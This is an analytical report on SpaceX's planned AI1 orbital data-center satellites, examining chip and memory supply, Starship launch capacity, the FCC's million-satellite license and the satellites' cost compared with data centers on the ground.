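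Starlink became reliable partly because SpaceX launched thousands of imperfect satellites, saw what broke and changed the next batch, as it did with the V2 Mini. Early Starlinks were small and cheap, and when one failed, the others filled the gap. SpaceX can learn from AI1 failures too, but each one would destroy an expensive computer, and some faults, such as slow leaks or radiation damage, may take months to appear. If the first AI1s fly in late 2027, a factory that reached its full rate that December would be building hundreds of satellites a month before SpaceX knew how the first ones were aging.

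## Can the chips for a gigawatt a year be supplied?

Enough chips can be supplied. A gigawatt a year of AI1s would need about 480,000 to 600,000 Nvidia graphics processors, and SpaceX expects to install that many on the ground every two or three months. It is less certain that SpaceX will want to send them to orbit, because customers already pay well for computing on the ground, where the company plans to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027.

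### A rack without the rack

The standard Vera Rubin NVL72 is a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. Eighteen of its trays each hold four GPUs and two general-purpose processors, and nine more hold switches that connect all 72 GPUs. Each GPU is a package containing two large processor chips and eight stacks of fast memory. Nvidia has sometimes counted the two chips as two GPUs, so published totals can differ by a factor of two. Here, each package counts as one GPU.

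The design suits a satellite because most of the data stays inside the cabinet. The links inside an NVL72 carry about 260 terabytes per second, roughly 200 times the 10 terabits per second that SatNews gave for the satellite's total traffic. A large AI model fits in the memory of one rack, so one satellite can process a query without using other satellites.

The orbital version can leave out much of what surrounds the chips. It needs no heavy cabinet, no sliding trays for technicians, and no equipment to convert alternating current to direct current, since solar panels already produce direct current. On the August earnings call, Musk called the result "a radical simplification of the normal NVL72 rack" and said he expected it to cost less, according to SpaceX's transcript. NVIDIA said the same month that the two companies were still working to adapt the system for orbit.

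The biggest difference is power. Published estimates for the ground rack range from about 190 kilowatts when set for efficiency to 230 when set for speed. AI1's 150 kilowatts is 65 to 79% of that, so SpaceX could fit fewer GPUs or run all 72 more slowly.

Running them more slowly costs less than it sounds. A processor at a lower clock speed also needs less voltage, and in the ideal case power varies with the cube of the speed:

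speed ÷ full speed = (power ÷ full power)^(1/3)

At 79% of full power, the chips would run at 92% of full speed, and at 65% they would run at 87%. The real loss would be larger, because the memory and switches don't save power in the same way. Running each chip at lower power also means that SpaceX must buy more chips for each gigawatt. A gigawatt of AI1s with 72 GPUs each would hold 480,000 GPUs, while a gigawatt of ground racks at 190 to 230 kilowatts would hold 313,000 to 379,000. This would help if power is scarce, but it would make a chip shortage worse.

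Musk's larger version, with about 250 kilowatts at peak, would remove most of the compromise. It would also need fewer GPUs for each gigawatt.

### How many GPUs, and out of how many

The calculation multiplies the number of satellites by 72. The last column compares the result with the 200,000 GPUs a month that Musk expected SpaceX to install for the rest of 2026.

| Satellite, and how SpaceX counts the gigawatt | Satellites per year | GPUs per year | Months of supply at 200,000 a month |
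|---|---|---|---|
| June specification, peak power | 6,667 | 480,000 | 2.4 |
| June specification, average power | 8,333 | 600,000 | 3 |
| Larger version, peak power | 4,000 | 288,000 | 1.4 |
| Larger version, average power | 6,250 | 450,000 | 2.3 |

Musk gave the monthly figure on SpaceX's third-quarter earnings call on October 20, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 covered at length in *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The figure refers to the GB300, the generation before Rubin. One published transcript has 20,000 instead of 220,000 in a later answer, but the investment newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rules out the smaller number because it wouldn't fit the growth in power that SpaceX described on the same call.

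But the 200,000 was a forecast, and SpaceX had been adding GPUs much more slowly until then. It added 0.3 gigawatts in the whole third quarter, or 150,000 to 214,000 GPUs at Cape Fear's estimate of 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each. At that pace, a gigawatt of AI1s would use seven months to a year of SpaceX's GPU supply.

Nvidia's total output is much larger. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected it to ship about 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026. Huang was counting two GPUs per package, so that is about 10 million packages, and a year of AI1s would need 5 or 6% of that number. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that SpaceX's chip purchases for 2027 would equal 29 to 58% of Nvidia's current annualized revenue, compared with 16% for Nvidia's largest direct customer now. Those purchases are for about 10 gigawatts, so one more gigawatt would add purchases equal to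 another 3 to 6% of that revenue, or somewhat more if AI1 runs its chips slowly.

These numbers are for a full year at the target rate. If its production rate rose in a straight line from October, SpaceX would have to build 830 to 1,040 satellites, holding 60,000 to 75,000 GPUs, to reach the target rate at the end of December 2027. That is 9 to 11 days of GPU supply at the October forecast, or four to six weeks at the third-quarter pace. A shortage severe enough to keep SpaceX from getting that many GPUs would first have wrecked its plans for data centers on the ground.

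Gigasat would need 18 to 23 finished orbital computers a day, in a form that no one had yet flown. If Nvidia and SpaceX are late in adapting the design, a plentiful supply of ordinary racks won't make up for the delay.

### Memory

On the August call, Musk said memory was the limiting factor for AI computing. He said output was growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more, and concluded that prices would rise.

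Each NVL72 has about 21 terabytes of fast memory stacked beside the GPUs and up to 54 terabytes of slower memory for the general-purpose processors. A year's production of AI1s would need 500,000 to 620,000 terabytes in total, which is roughly 1 to 2% of the working memory the world makes in a year. At Musk's figure of 20% growth a year, world output would grow by that much in about a month. The stacked memory is harder to get than this small share suggests, because it takes several times as much factory capacity per terabyte and few companies make it.

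Most of this memory comes in Nvidia's packages, so SpaceX won't have to source it separately. A memory shortage would mean fewer or more expensive GPUs for all of Nvidia's customers, and SpaceX would then have to divide its share between data centers on the ground and in orbit.

### What the chips could earn on the ground

In 2026, SpaceX sharply increased the computing capacity it plans to build on the ground. It measures this capacity as nameplate compute, which, according to Cape Fear Advisors, is the number of GPUs installed times the power each one draws, excluding cooling and electrical losses. The figures are therefore roughly comparable with AI1's 150 kilowatts.

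| Date | Nameplate compute on the ground |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 GW |
| September 30, 2026 | 1.7 GW |
| End of 2026, expected in October | 2.5 to 3 GW |
| End of 2027, expected in August | "closer to 10 gigawatts" than 5 |
| End of 2027, expected in October | At least 13 GW |

Musk said in August that SpaceX would receive "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. If SpaceX kept installing 200,000 GPUs a month and all were Rubins, it would add about 6 to 8 gigawatts in a year. Adding 10 gigawatts would take roughly 260,000 to 320,000 a month. One training cluster, which Musk wants to finish by the middle of 2027, is to have 440,000 Rubin GPUs, according to 金融界. That is nearly as many as a year's production of AI1 satellites would need.

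SpaceX's ground computers also make a lot of money. Its AI business had $7.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter, more than Starlink, helped by computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen told investors in August that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year.

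Johnsen's claim is probably true of the newest contracts but not of the whole fleet. Cape Fear Advisors puts revenue at about $15 a year for each watt of computing and the investment at $22.50 to $34.50 a watt, so on average revenue takes 1.5 to 2.3 years to cover the investment, before running expenses. Musk guessed that Rubins would bring in $30 to $50 a watt each year, which would shorten that to between 5 and 14 months. For the claim to hold, prices for new computing must be at least 1.5 to 2.3 times the current average and stay there for about a year.

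A GPU can also earn money in orbit, so SpaceX loses only the revenue it would have made on the ground while the satellite is waiting for launch or climbing to its working orbit, and after any fault that a technician could have repaired. At $15 a watt, AI1's computer would earn about $2.25 million a year on the ground. A three-month wait would therefore cost about $560,000 per satellite, or $3.75 billion for a gigawatt of them. At Musk's $30 to $50 a watt, it would cost two to three times as much.

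The 830 to 1,040 satellites on the straight-line path to the 2027 goal would need chips for 125 megawatts, a little over 1% of what SpaceX plans to add on the ground that year. The cost would be modest for a company that expected to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on equipment and construction in the last quarter of 2026 alone. Chips for a full gigawatt would be a bigger sacrifice, about a tenth of the planned ground additions, and SpaceX would have to make it every year.

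SpaceX could keep the loss small by using the same computer design in satellites and in data centers on the ground, as Musk intends. If the satellites are late, their computers can go into a data center instead. But a manager with an impatient customer on the ground could then also easily take computers meant for satellites.

### Is power the real limit?

The counterargument is that SpaceX may run out of places to plug its chips in. A GPU without electricity earns nothing, so a satellite that brings its own power would not take revenue from the ground at all. In simplified form:

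computing that runs = the smaller of (chips available) and (power on the ground + power in orbit)

Each satellite adds to total computing if there are more chips than power on the ground to run them, but if chips are the scarcer of the two, it only moves computing from the ground to orbit.

Musk said in August that memory was the limit, but on the October call he said that power, cooling and infrastructure held back AI deployment more than chips did. Independent evidence supports his October claim. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 9 gigawatts of data center capacity that SpaceX had in progress or planned in early November, but only a little over 8 gigawatts of power supply. SpaceX often finds power for a site after construction has begun, and it was trying to buy hundreds of homes near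 one site, partly because of noise complaints.

But SpaceX is planning for chips to be the limit. In August Musk wanted projects totaling 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, and expected about 15 gigawatts to be ready in time. GPUs cost far more than the equipment around them, so it makes sense to have spare power rather than idle chips. If SpaceX had 15 gigawatts of power but only enough chips to use 13, a gigawatt in orbit would not increase its total computing.

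If SpaceX instead reached only the 8 gigawatts of capacity that SemiAnalysis could find, but still bought 13 gigawatts of chips, 5 gigawatts of chips would sit idle. Orbit would then be a valuable place to put them, but SpaceX could have only about an eighth of a gigawatt of satellites by that time. It could deal with most of the surplus sooner by delaying orders, renting space in other companies' buildings or selling the chips.

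Ground construction is also fast. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that SpaceX finished one building in Memphis in about five months and expected to complete another nearby in about four. SemiAnalysis, which is optimistic about SpaceX, found only 3.6 gigawatts under construction in November, so Musk could miss the 13 gigawatts by a wide margin. But in August, Musk called data centers on the ground "trivial" compared with reusable rockets. If SpaceX believes this, it has little need for orbital power in 2027.

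The argument is much stronger at larger scales. The United States generates about 500 gigawatts on average, so adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year would take another fifth of the country's present output every year. SpaceX may reasonably accept lower earnings on the first gigawatt to learn how to build satellites before it needs them, but it would have to be patient while customers are offering high prices for the same chips.

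### One supplier

SpaceX describes the satellite's design on its website as open to any chip vendor. But Musk said on the August call that the company had decided to build "exclusively on NVIDIA" from then on because it considered Vera Rubin the best design.

A satellite can have standard connections for power, coolant and data that would accept another company's computer, even if SpaceX has no plans to buy one. But to change suppliers, engineers would have to test the new computer for radiation and vibration and move the software to it, so the open design is a weak safeguard for the 2027 satellites. The exclusive arrangement with Nvidia probably helps supply in the short term, because giving Nvidia all its business puts SpaceX in a better position to ask for a large share of the output.

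Exclusivity is harder to reconcile with SpaceX's plan to make its own chips. Musk may have meant it to cover only the chips that SpaceX buys, or only the next few years.

### Terafab

In March, Musk announced Terafab, a joint SpaceX and Tesla factory that would make chips for robots, AI and space data centers, starting with a smaller "advanced technology fab" in Austin, according to Fortune (2026). The main factory will be in Grimes County, about an hour northwest of Houston.

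Terafab's stated size and cost have varied widely between announcements. Manufacturing Dive (2026) reported that a public notice in May gave $55 billion for the initial investment and up to $119 billion with later phases. In August the first phase was $16.8 billion, with 3,000 jobs, and the Office of the Texas Governor announced a $30 million state grant. The companies may have divided the project into smaller phases. Electrek's *Tesla, SpaceX confirm ‘Terafab’ chip fab site* (2026) gives the finished size as more than 100 million square feet, about nine times the maximum that Gigasat's land could hold.

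Construction has only just started. On December 3, 2026, Graves (2026), in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*, reported the groundbreaking for the local television station KXXV. The public schedule from there is:

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Start setting up equipment in Austin | First half of 2027 |
| First test chip, in Austin | May or June 2027 |
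| Volume production | Third or fourth quarter of 2028 |

Musk gave the first two dates on Tesla's October earnings call, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026). The test chip will contain SRAM, a simple kind of memory, rather than a processor. SRAM cells repeat the same pattern millions of times, which makes manufacturing faults easy to locate. InternetUA's *Маск планує запустити серійне виробництво чипів Terafab у 2028 році* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, quotes Musk as allowing a wide margin of error even for this step.

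Terafab therefore can't supply the 2027 satellites. Even if it meets its schedule, it will begin volume production at least six months after the date of the gigawatt goal. Under an earlier schedule, which Jon Peddie Research described in August, the Grimes County factory would have made its first chips by late 2027. These would have included the D3, a radiation-hardened processor for SpaceX. That would also have been too late, because new processors must be packaged, tested and built into computers before they can go into satellites, and the first chips from a new factory usually have many defects.

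The 2028 date is doubtful. Cherney (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*, reported a target of the third quarter, and Musk called the schedule "very aggressive" in Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). The schedule allows 19 to 25 months from groundbreaking, but InternetUA notes that advanced chip factories in the United States can take three years or more. If this one takes three years, production would start at the end of 2029.

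Equipment is one of the main risks. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered any, Musk did not answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. Intel joined the project in April and should help by bringing experience that neither SpaceX nor Tesla has.

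Terafab matters for the later targets. At 72 GPUs per AI1, 100 gigawatts a year would take 48 to 60 million GPU packages, about five or six times the 10 million Huang expected Nvidia to ship over two years. Ten gigawatts a year, which Musk hopes to reach by about the end of 2028, would take 4.8 to 6 million. Terafab would have been in volume production for a few months at most by then, so nearly all of those packages would have to come from Nvidia as well.

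## Can the satellites be launched as fast as they are built?

At its present pace, Starship could not launch the satellites as fast as the factory is meant to build them. At 100 tons per flight, SpaceX would need about 143 Starship launches to put a gigawatt of AI1 satellites in orbit, or one every two and a half days for a year. Starship's two most recent flights, in September and November 2026, were 46 days apart. In 46 days, a factory running at the target rate would build about 840 satellites, and one flight could carry roughly 48 of them.

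### Flights per gigawatt

The 143 launches come from dividing a year's output, about 14,300 tons, by Starship's planned payload. The number could range from 114 to 179, depending on which of SpaceX's power specifications are peak and which are average.

On the August earnings call, Musk put Falcon's capacity at 2,500 tons a year and the rest of the world's at about 300. But SpaceX counted 78 launches and 1,041 tons in the first half of 2026, a pace of only about 2,100 tons a year. At that average of 13 tons per launch, lifting a gigawatt of AI1s a year would take more than 1,000 Falcon launches, even if the satellites fit inside.

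Starship will probably carry less than 100 tons to the sun-synchronous orbit that AI1 needs. Earth's rotation gives a rocket flying east from Texas about 0.4 kilometers per second. A sun-synchronous orbit runs nearly north-south and slightly westward, so a rocket has to supply about half a kilometer per second more to reach it than it would flying east. By a rough calculation, this would reduce Starship's payload by a fifth to a third.

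Volume may be the tighter limit. If each layer of folded solar panel takes up 1 to 2 centimeters, including hinges and gaps, the array would fill 6 to 12 cubic meters. The radiator, computer and frame might add another 6. Estimates put Starship's payload bay at around 1,000 cubic meters, but the bay narrows toward the nose, and a square stack of flat satellites can cover at most 64% of its round floor. That leaves room for about 35 to 53 satellites, and fewer if SpaceX releases them as it does Starlinks, one at a time through a slot in the ship's side.

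SpaceX has not said how many AI1s would fit on a Starship. The only published number is Basenor's 30 to 50, which is close to this estimate. The table also includes 26, the number of Starlink V3s that Starship has carried on each orbital flight so far.

| What limits the load | Flights per gigawatt | Days between flights |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, at 100 tons per flight | 114 to 179 | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| Mass, at 67 to 80 tons per flight | 143 to 267 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
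| Room for 50 satellites | 133 to 167 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| Room for 30 satellites | 222 to 278 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Room for 26 satellites | 256 to 321 | 1.1 to 1.4 |

A realistic figure is therefore closer to 200 flights than to 143.

### Starship's record

The current rocket is the third version of Starship, called V3, a name it shares with the Starlink satellites it carries. It flew twice in the three months before the August call, and neither flight reached orbit. After the second, on July 24, the ship came down in the ocean and was still floating 11 days later. Musk said SpaceX would recover it for study. He also said he considered the heat shield, "arguably the single biggest problem," solved.

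The next two flights, in September and November, reached orbit. Each carried 26 Starlink V3s weighing 46 to 52 tons in total, about half of what Starship is supposed to lift. The satellites may have taken up all the room, or SpaceX may have been cautious with a new rocket.

Musk's short-term forecasts for Starship have been optimistic, though not wildly so. In August Musk expected the next flight at the end of that month, with a possible attempt to catch the returning ship. The flight took place four weeks late, and the first catch after an orbital flight came in November. Catching the ship matters because SpaceX can't afford to build a new one every two or three days. The number it needs depends on how quickly it can prepare each one to fly again:

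ships needed = flights per day × days from one flight to the next

SpaceX would need 12 ships to make 143 flights a year if each took 30 days to fly again, but only three if each took a week. Nobody knows the real turnaround time yet. The ship from November had not returned to orbit by December 1.

On the same call, Musk predicted that Starship would probably be flying at least once a day within about a year. To get from one flight every 46 days in November to one a day in August 2027, SpaceX would have to double its flight rate about every seven weeks. Falcon's flight rate grew much more slowly. Falcon 9 flew eight times in 2016, about Starship's current yearly pace, and the Falcon family did not pass 130 launches a year until 2024. Starship has advantages that Falcon lacked in 2016, including an operator that already launches three times a week and has plenty of its own satellites to carry.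 Even so, to launch a gigawatt of satellites in 2028, SpaceX would have to increase Starship's flight rate in about one year as much as it increased Falcon's in eight.

### Launch sites and flight limits

Regulators limit how often Starship may fly from each site, partly because of noise and disruption to air traffic. These limits add up to about 145 launches a year, according to *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (2026) by Glenn Canales, who writes the newsletter Satellite Insights.

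| Site | Starship launches allowed per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | In use; SpaceX is adding pads |
| Pad 39A, Florida | 44 | SpaceX was preparing it in August |
| Pad 37, Florida | 76 | SpaceX was preparing it in August |
| Louisiana | None yet | Planned |

The permitted launches are almost exactly enough for one gigawatt a year if every flight carries 100 tons of AI1s and nothing else. They are well short of the 365 a year that Musk forecast. Regulators can raise the limits, as they did in 2025 when they increased Starbase's from five launches a year to 25, but each increase usually takes an environmental review.

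Launches from Texas alone could carry only 0.17 gigawatts of AI1s (25 flights of 100 tons each, or 2,500 tons), so a higher rate depends on Florida. The Federal Aviation Administration has approved Starship launches from Pad 39A, according to KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing*. On the August call, SpaceX said it was making significant progress toward activating both Florida pads but gave no dates.

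Launch direction is another difficulty, because a rocket bound for a sun-synchronous orbit flies roughly north or south, and Mexico lies south of Starbase. Louisiana has hundreds of miles of open water to its south, which may be part of its appeal. The enthusiast blogger chrisprophet, in *SpaceX Big League*, expects SpaceX to use the Louisiana site for polar flights and Starmind, though this is speculation.

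The launch site passes under a dawn-dusk orbit only around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time, so nearly all AI1 flights would launch close to those hours. That is no problem at one flight every two days, but ten gigawatts a year would require four or more flights a day, probably from several pads within the same hour or two.

### Other uses for the same rockets

AI1 will share Starship with Starlink V3 satellites. SpaceX hopes to launch 1,000 V3s by August 2027, which would take about 38 flights at 26 satellites each, or 17 at 60. If V3 production reached the 5,000 to 10,000 a year that Gulf News gave as a possibility, they alone would need 88 to 200 flights a year carrying 100 tons each.

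SpaceX's next satellites for mobile phones also need Starship. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said on the August call that SpaceX would start launching them in 2027 and begin service at the end of that year. In October, SatNews reported that the FCC had approved 15,000 satellites for this kind of service.

SpaceX is also building a version of Starship to land NASA's astronauts on the Moon. Under Shotwell's schedule, it would dock with Orion, NASA's crew capsule, in 2027, then make a cargo flight to the Moon, and land people in 2028. A Starship going to the Moon must refuel in Earth orbit, and outside estimates range from about ten to nearly 20 tanker flights per landing.

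If SpaceX made 145 flights in 2028 and used 38 for Starlink V3s and 15 for each of two lunar missions, it would have 77 left. At 100 tons per flight, those flights could carry about 0.54 gigawatts of AI1s. Any flights for mobile satellites would reduce that amount.

SpaceX also has stronger reasons to launch the other payloads first. V3s would improve a service that already has paying customers, and NASA is waiting for its lander. License deadlines matter less. The FCC (2026) has authorized 15,000 second-generation Starlinks, and SpaceX must have half of them working by December 1, 2028, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*. But V2 Minis count toward that total and fly on Falcon. SpaceX has until 2033 to launch its first AI satellite.

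### The license for a million satellites

An American company can't operate satellites without permission from the FCC, which regulates their radio signals. SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026, and the FCC (2026) opened the application for public comment five days later. On November 25, the agency's Space Bureau approved up to a million satellites, the largest constellation ever proposed, in an order of only 14 pages. The bureau found that approval would let SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology that advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence" (quoted in David, 2026, *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*).

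The main terms, as CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* and Canales described them, are:

| Subject | What the FCC decided |
|---|---|
| Orbits | Six combinations of altitude and tilt, between 500 and 1,002 kilometers |
| Radio | Two frequency bands, only for backup and emergency control of the satellites |
| Interference | SpaceX must coordinate with other operators, can't claim protection from them, and must stop transmitting at once if it causes documented harm |
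| Deadlines | One satellite by November 2033, then 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040 |
| Length | 15 years, starting when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works |
| Debris | Disposal plan accepted only for satellites below 600 kilometers |
| Bond | None |

Satellite companies have often had to post a bond, which they lose if they miss their deadlines. Under new rules, SpaceX doesn't have to post one because it was not competing in a "processing round," in which the FCC considers rival applications for the same frequencies together. SpaceX therefore risks little money if it never builds the constellation.

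The debris condition matters most to the factory. Below 600 kilometers, the thin upper atmosphere drags a dead satellite down fairly soon, and AI1's large, light wings should make it fall faster than a compact satellite would. Higher up, a dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades or centuries. According to Canales, SpaceX's layout puts nearly all of its satellites above 600 kilometers, so the FCC must accept a fuller plan before the company can fill most of its orbits. SpaceX also asked to leave some dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun instead of burning them up, and the FCC put off that decision.

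None of this should delay the first satellites, which could orbit below the line. Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, reported that they would fly just below some Canadian satellites.

### Objections

Amazon's satellite internet business, its competitor Viasat, and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to reject the application. The FCC denied all three petitions. Amazon and Viasat compete with SpaceX and had an interest in slowing it down, but radio interference is a legitimate concern for any operator that shares a frequency band. The limits on radio use address much of that concern, because the AI satellites will normally communicate by laser.

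The astronomers got much less. Sunlight reflecting off satellites leaves streaks in telescope images, and satellites in dawn-dusk orbits are in sunlight even when the sky below is dark. Xinhua's *U.S. grants SpaceX to deploy 1 mln satellites for data centers* (2026) reported that the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. The FCC answered that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The society replied that no other licensing agency can take these concerns into account.

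The Secure World Foundation, which studies how to keep space usable, wanted the FCC to examine collisions, pollution from launches, and the effects of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The FCC declined to carry out an environmental review. Collisions would be especially dangerous if SpaceX or its competitors used dawn-dusk orbits in both directions. One group of satellites would cross the equator northward at dawn and the other at dusk, so they would travel in opposite directions around nearly the same ring. Any collision between the two groups would be almost head-on, at about 15 kilometers per second.

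*Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the approval. They can ask the full Commission to review the bureau's decision and then go to federal court, but the license normally stays in force in the meantime. A challenge is therefore more likely to threaten the later expansion than the first launches.

Canales, who once worked at Viasat, concludes that the evidence supports a demonstration and "perhaps a pilot fleet," not hundreds of thousands of satellites. The launch numbers support this conclusion for the next few years. SpaceX says in its prospectus that its goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches a year. At 100 tons per launch, it would take about 14,300, or 39 a day. But one gigawatt would require only 6,667 to 8,333 satellites, which Starship could launch in two or three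 years within the existing flight limits.

### If the factory gets ahead of the rocket

If launches lag, finished satellites accumulate:

stock at year's end = stock at the start + satellites built − (flights × satellites per flight)

Suppose Gigasat reaches its full rate at the end of 2027, having built 830 satellites and launched none. In 2028 it builds another 6,667. If SpaceX has 50 Starship flights to spare for them, each carrying 48, it launches 2,400:

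830 + 6,667 − (50 × 48) = 5,097 satellites in storage

| AI1 flights in 2028 | In storage at year's end, 48 per flight | In storage at year's end, 30 per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7,113 | 7,257 |
| 50 | 5,097 | 5,997 |
| 100 | 2,697 | 4,497 |
| 143 | 633 | 3,207 |

Idle computers would be a much bigger problem than storage space. In the 50-flight case, an average of about 3,000 satellites would be waiting for launch during 2028. At $15 a year per watt, their computers could have earned about $6.7 billion on the ground that year. The processors would also get closer to obsolescence while they waited. Storage would still be a nuisance. At 250 square feet each, 5,097 satellites would cover about 1.3 million square feet, more than the existing terminal plant, though SpaceX could stack them.

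SpaceX would do better to build the rest of each satellite ahead of time and leave the computers earning money in data centers until a rocket was ready. A modest stock of unfinished satellites would be useful, because engineers could correct any faults found in the first satellites in orbit before launching the rest. But once SpaceX had a large enough stock, it would have to slow the factory to match the launch rate. It could hold the gigawatt rate for a month and then cut production until Starship caught up.

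## What must a satellite cost for the factory to make sense?

An AI1 would have to cost about $1.2 million, not counting its computer, to match the price of a data center on the ground. That assumes SpaceX can launch the satellite for $100 a kilogram and that it works for five years. Starlink's costs suggest that an AI1 built today would cost roughly twice as much. Volume production could close that gap, but it can't make up for expensive launches or satellites that fail early.

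### The three parts of the price

Computing in orbit requires a computer, a satellite to power and cool it, and a launch. The costs below are per watt of peak power.

The computer is the most expensive part of the satellite. At the end of 2025, SpaceX had 0.8 gigawatts of computing and servers and networking equipment that had cost it $22.7 billion, or about $28 a watt. *Orbital Compute Capital Cost*, an anonymous online model that is useful only as a cross-check, gives $25 to $40 a watt and adds 8 to 30% for adapting the hardware to space.

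SpaceX has published no price for the satellite, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. SpaceX records its satellites at cost, including launch, and the total rose by $4.4 billion in 2025. It launched a little over 3,000 Starlinks that year on 122 rockets, so each one cost about $1.4 million to build and launch. Figures in *SpaceX Initiation Report* (Granda, 2026), an analysis for the research firm PitchBook, imply that a Falcon 9 launch with a reused booster costs about $18 million. Subtracting launch costs leaves about $0.7 million per satellite, or perhaps $0.9 million, because the $4.4 billion increase is net of satellites that SpaceX retired during the year.

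A V2 Mini weighs about 600 kilograms, so it costs $1,200 to $1,500 a kilogram to build. If the computer made up 500 of AI1's 2,143 kilograms, and the rest cost the same per kilogram as a V2 Mini, the rest would cost $2.0 to $2.4 million, or $13 to $16 a watt. The anonymous model gives a much wider range of $8 to $35 a watt. AI1 could be cheaper per kilogram than a Starlink because it has no complex antennas, or more expensive because of its radiator.

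The launch part depends on the satellite's specific power, which for AI1 is 70 watts per kilogram:

launch cost per watt = launch price per kilogram ÷ watts per kilogram

$1,000 ÷ 70 ≈ $14

$100 ÷ 70 ≈ $1.40

Estimates of today's launch cost vary. The consulting firm Bain & Company gives about $600 a kilogram for Falcon 9. *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), gives $1,500. Granda's figures work out to about $1,200 a kilogram for a typical load of Starlinks, or $17 a watt for AI1. Granda expects Starship to cut SpaceX's launch costs by about 80% in the long run, which would bring AI1's launch cost down to about $3.50 a watt.

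At $1,000 a kilogram, a Starship flight carrying 100 tons costs $100 million, roughly what outsiders think it costs to build the entire vehicle. To reach $100 a kilogram, a flight must cost $10 million, which is possible only if both stages fly many times with little repair. If only 30 AI1 satellites fit inside, launching them on a $10 million flight costs $2.20 a watt instead of $1.40.

### What the same watt costs on the ground

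Since the computer costs much the same in either place, the satellite and its launch have to compete with a building, its power supply and its cooling. Published figures for these range widely:

- $11.30 a watt is the property firm JLL's worldwide average for 2026, as reported by New Space Economy. It leaves out land and much of the special equipment that AI computers need.
- $17 a watt is the figure in Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026), which puts orbit at $75, also without the computer.
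- $2.70 a watt is what SpaceX spent on its first two Colossus II clusters, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

The last figure comes from a draft of the prospectus, and SpaceX removed it before publication. It can't include the computers, which cost about ten times as much. Morningstar therefore leaves out most of the investment when it concludes that SpaceX earns it back in under a month. If the figure is even roughly right, though, Gigasat's toughest competition is SpaceX's own data center construction in Memphis.

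A ground data center also has to buy electricity, which is the main thing orbit saves. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, with 20% extra for cooling and losses, a computer running at 80% of its peak uses about 59 cents of electricity a year per watt of peak power. Over five years that is about $3 per watt, less than a tenth of what the computer probably costs.

### The most that an AI1 can cost

Buildings last much longer than satellites, so a fair comparison spreads the cost of each over its life. Suppose that the ground facility costs $17 a watt and lasts 20 years, and that investors want 8% a year. Repaying the $17 then takes $1.73 a year, and electricity brings the total to $2.32. Five years of such payments are worth about $9.30 at the start, because later payments count for less. An AI1 that lasts five years can therefore cost at most:

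150,000 watts × $9.30 ≈ $1.4 million, including launch

At $100 a kilogram, launch takes $0.2 million of this and leaves $1.2 million for the satellite. At $1,000 a kilogram, launch alone costs $2.1 million, and SpaceX couldn't match costs on the ground even if the satellite were free.

| Cost of the ground facility | Most an AI1 can cost if it lasts 5 years | Most an AI1 can cost if it lasts 10 years |
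|---|---|---|
| $17 a watt | $1.2 million | $2.1 million |
| $11.30 a watt | $0.8 million | $1.5 million |
| $2.70 a watt | $0.3 million | $0.7 million |

*Without the computer, and with launch at $100 a kilogram.*

The ten-year column makes orbit look somewhat better than it is, because a ground operator can put new processors in the same building after five years, while the satellite has to keep its old ones. The table also assumes that SpaceX can get enough power on the ground.

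### What volume production does to the price

Manufacturers usually get cheaper as they gain experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time the total number built doubles. From the 100th satellite to the 6,667th, about a year's output at the target rate, production doubles just over six times:

log₂(6,667 ÷ 100) ≈ 6.06

At a 20% learning rate, unit cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. There are 6.06 doublings between the 100th satellite and the 6,667th, so the later one costs 0.8^6.06, or about 26%, as much. At a 10% learning rate, it costs 0.9^6.06, or about 53%, as much. For the 6,667th satellite to cost $1.2 million, the 100th could cost up to about $4.5 million at the 20% rate, but only $2.2 million at the 10% rate.

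The average satellite in that first year costs more than the last one. That average would be 36% of the 100th satellite's cost at the faster rate and 61% at the slower one.

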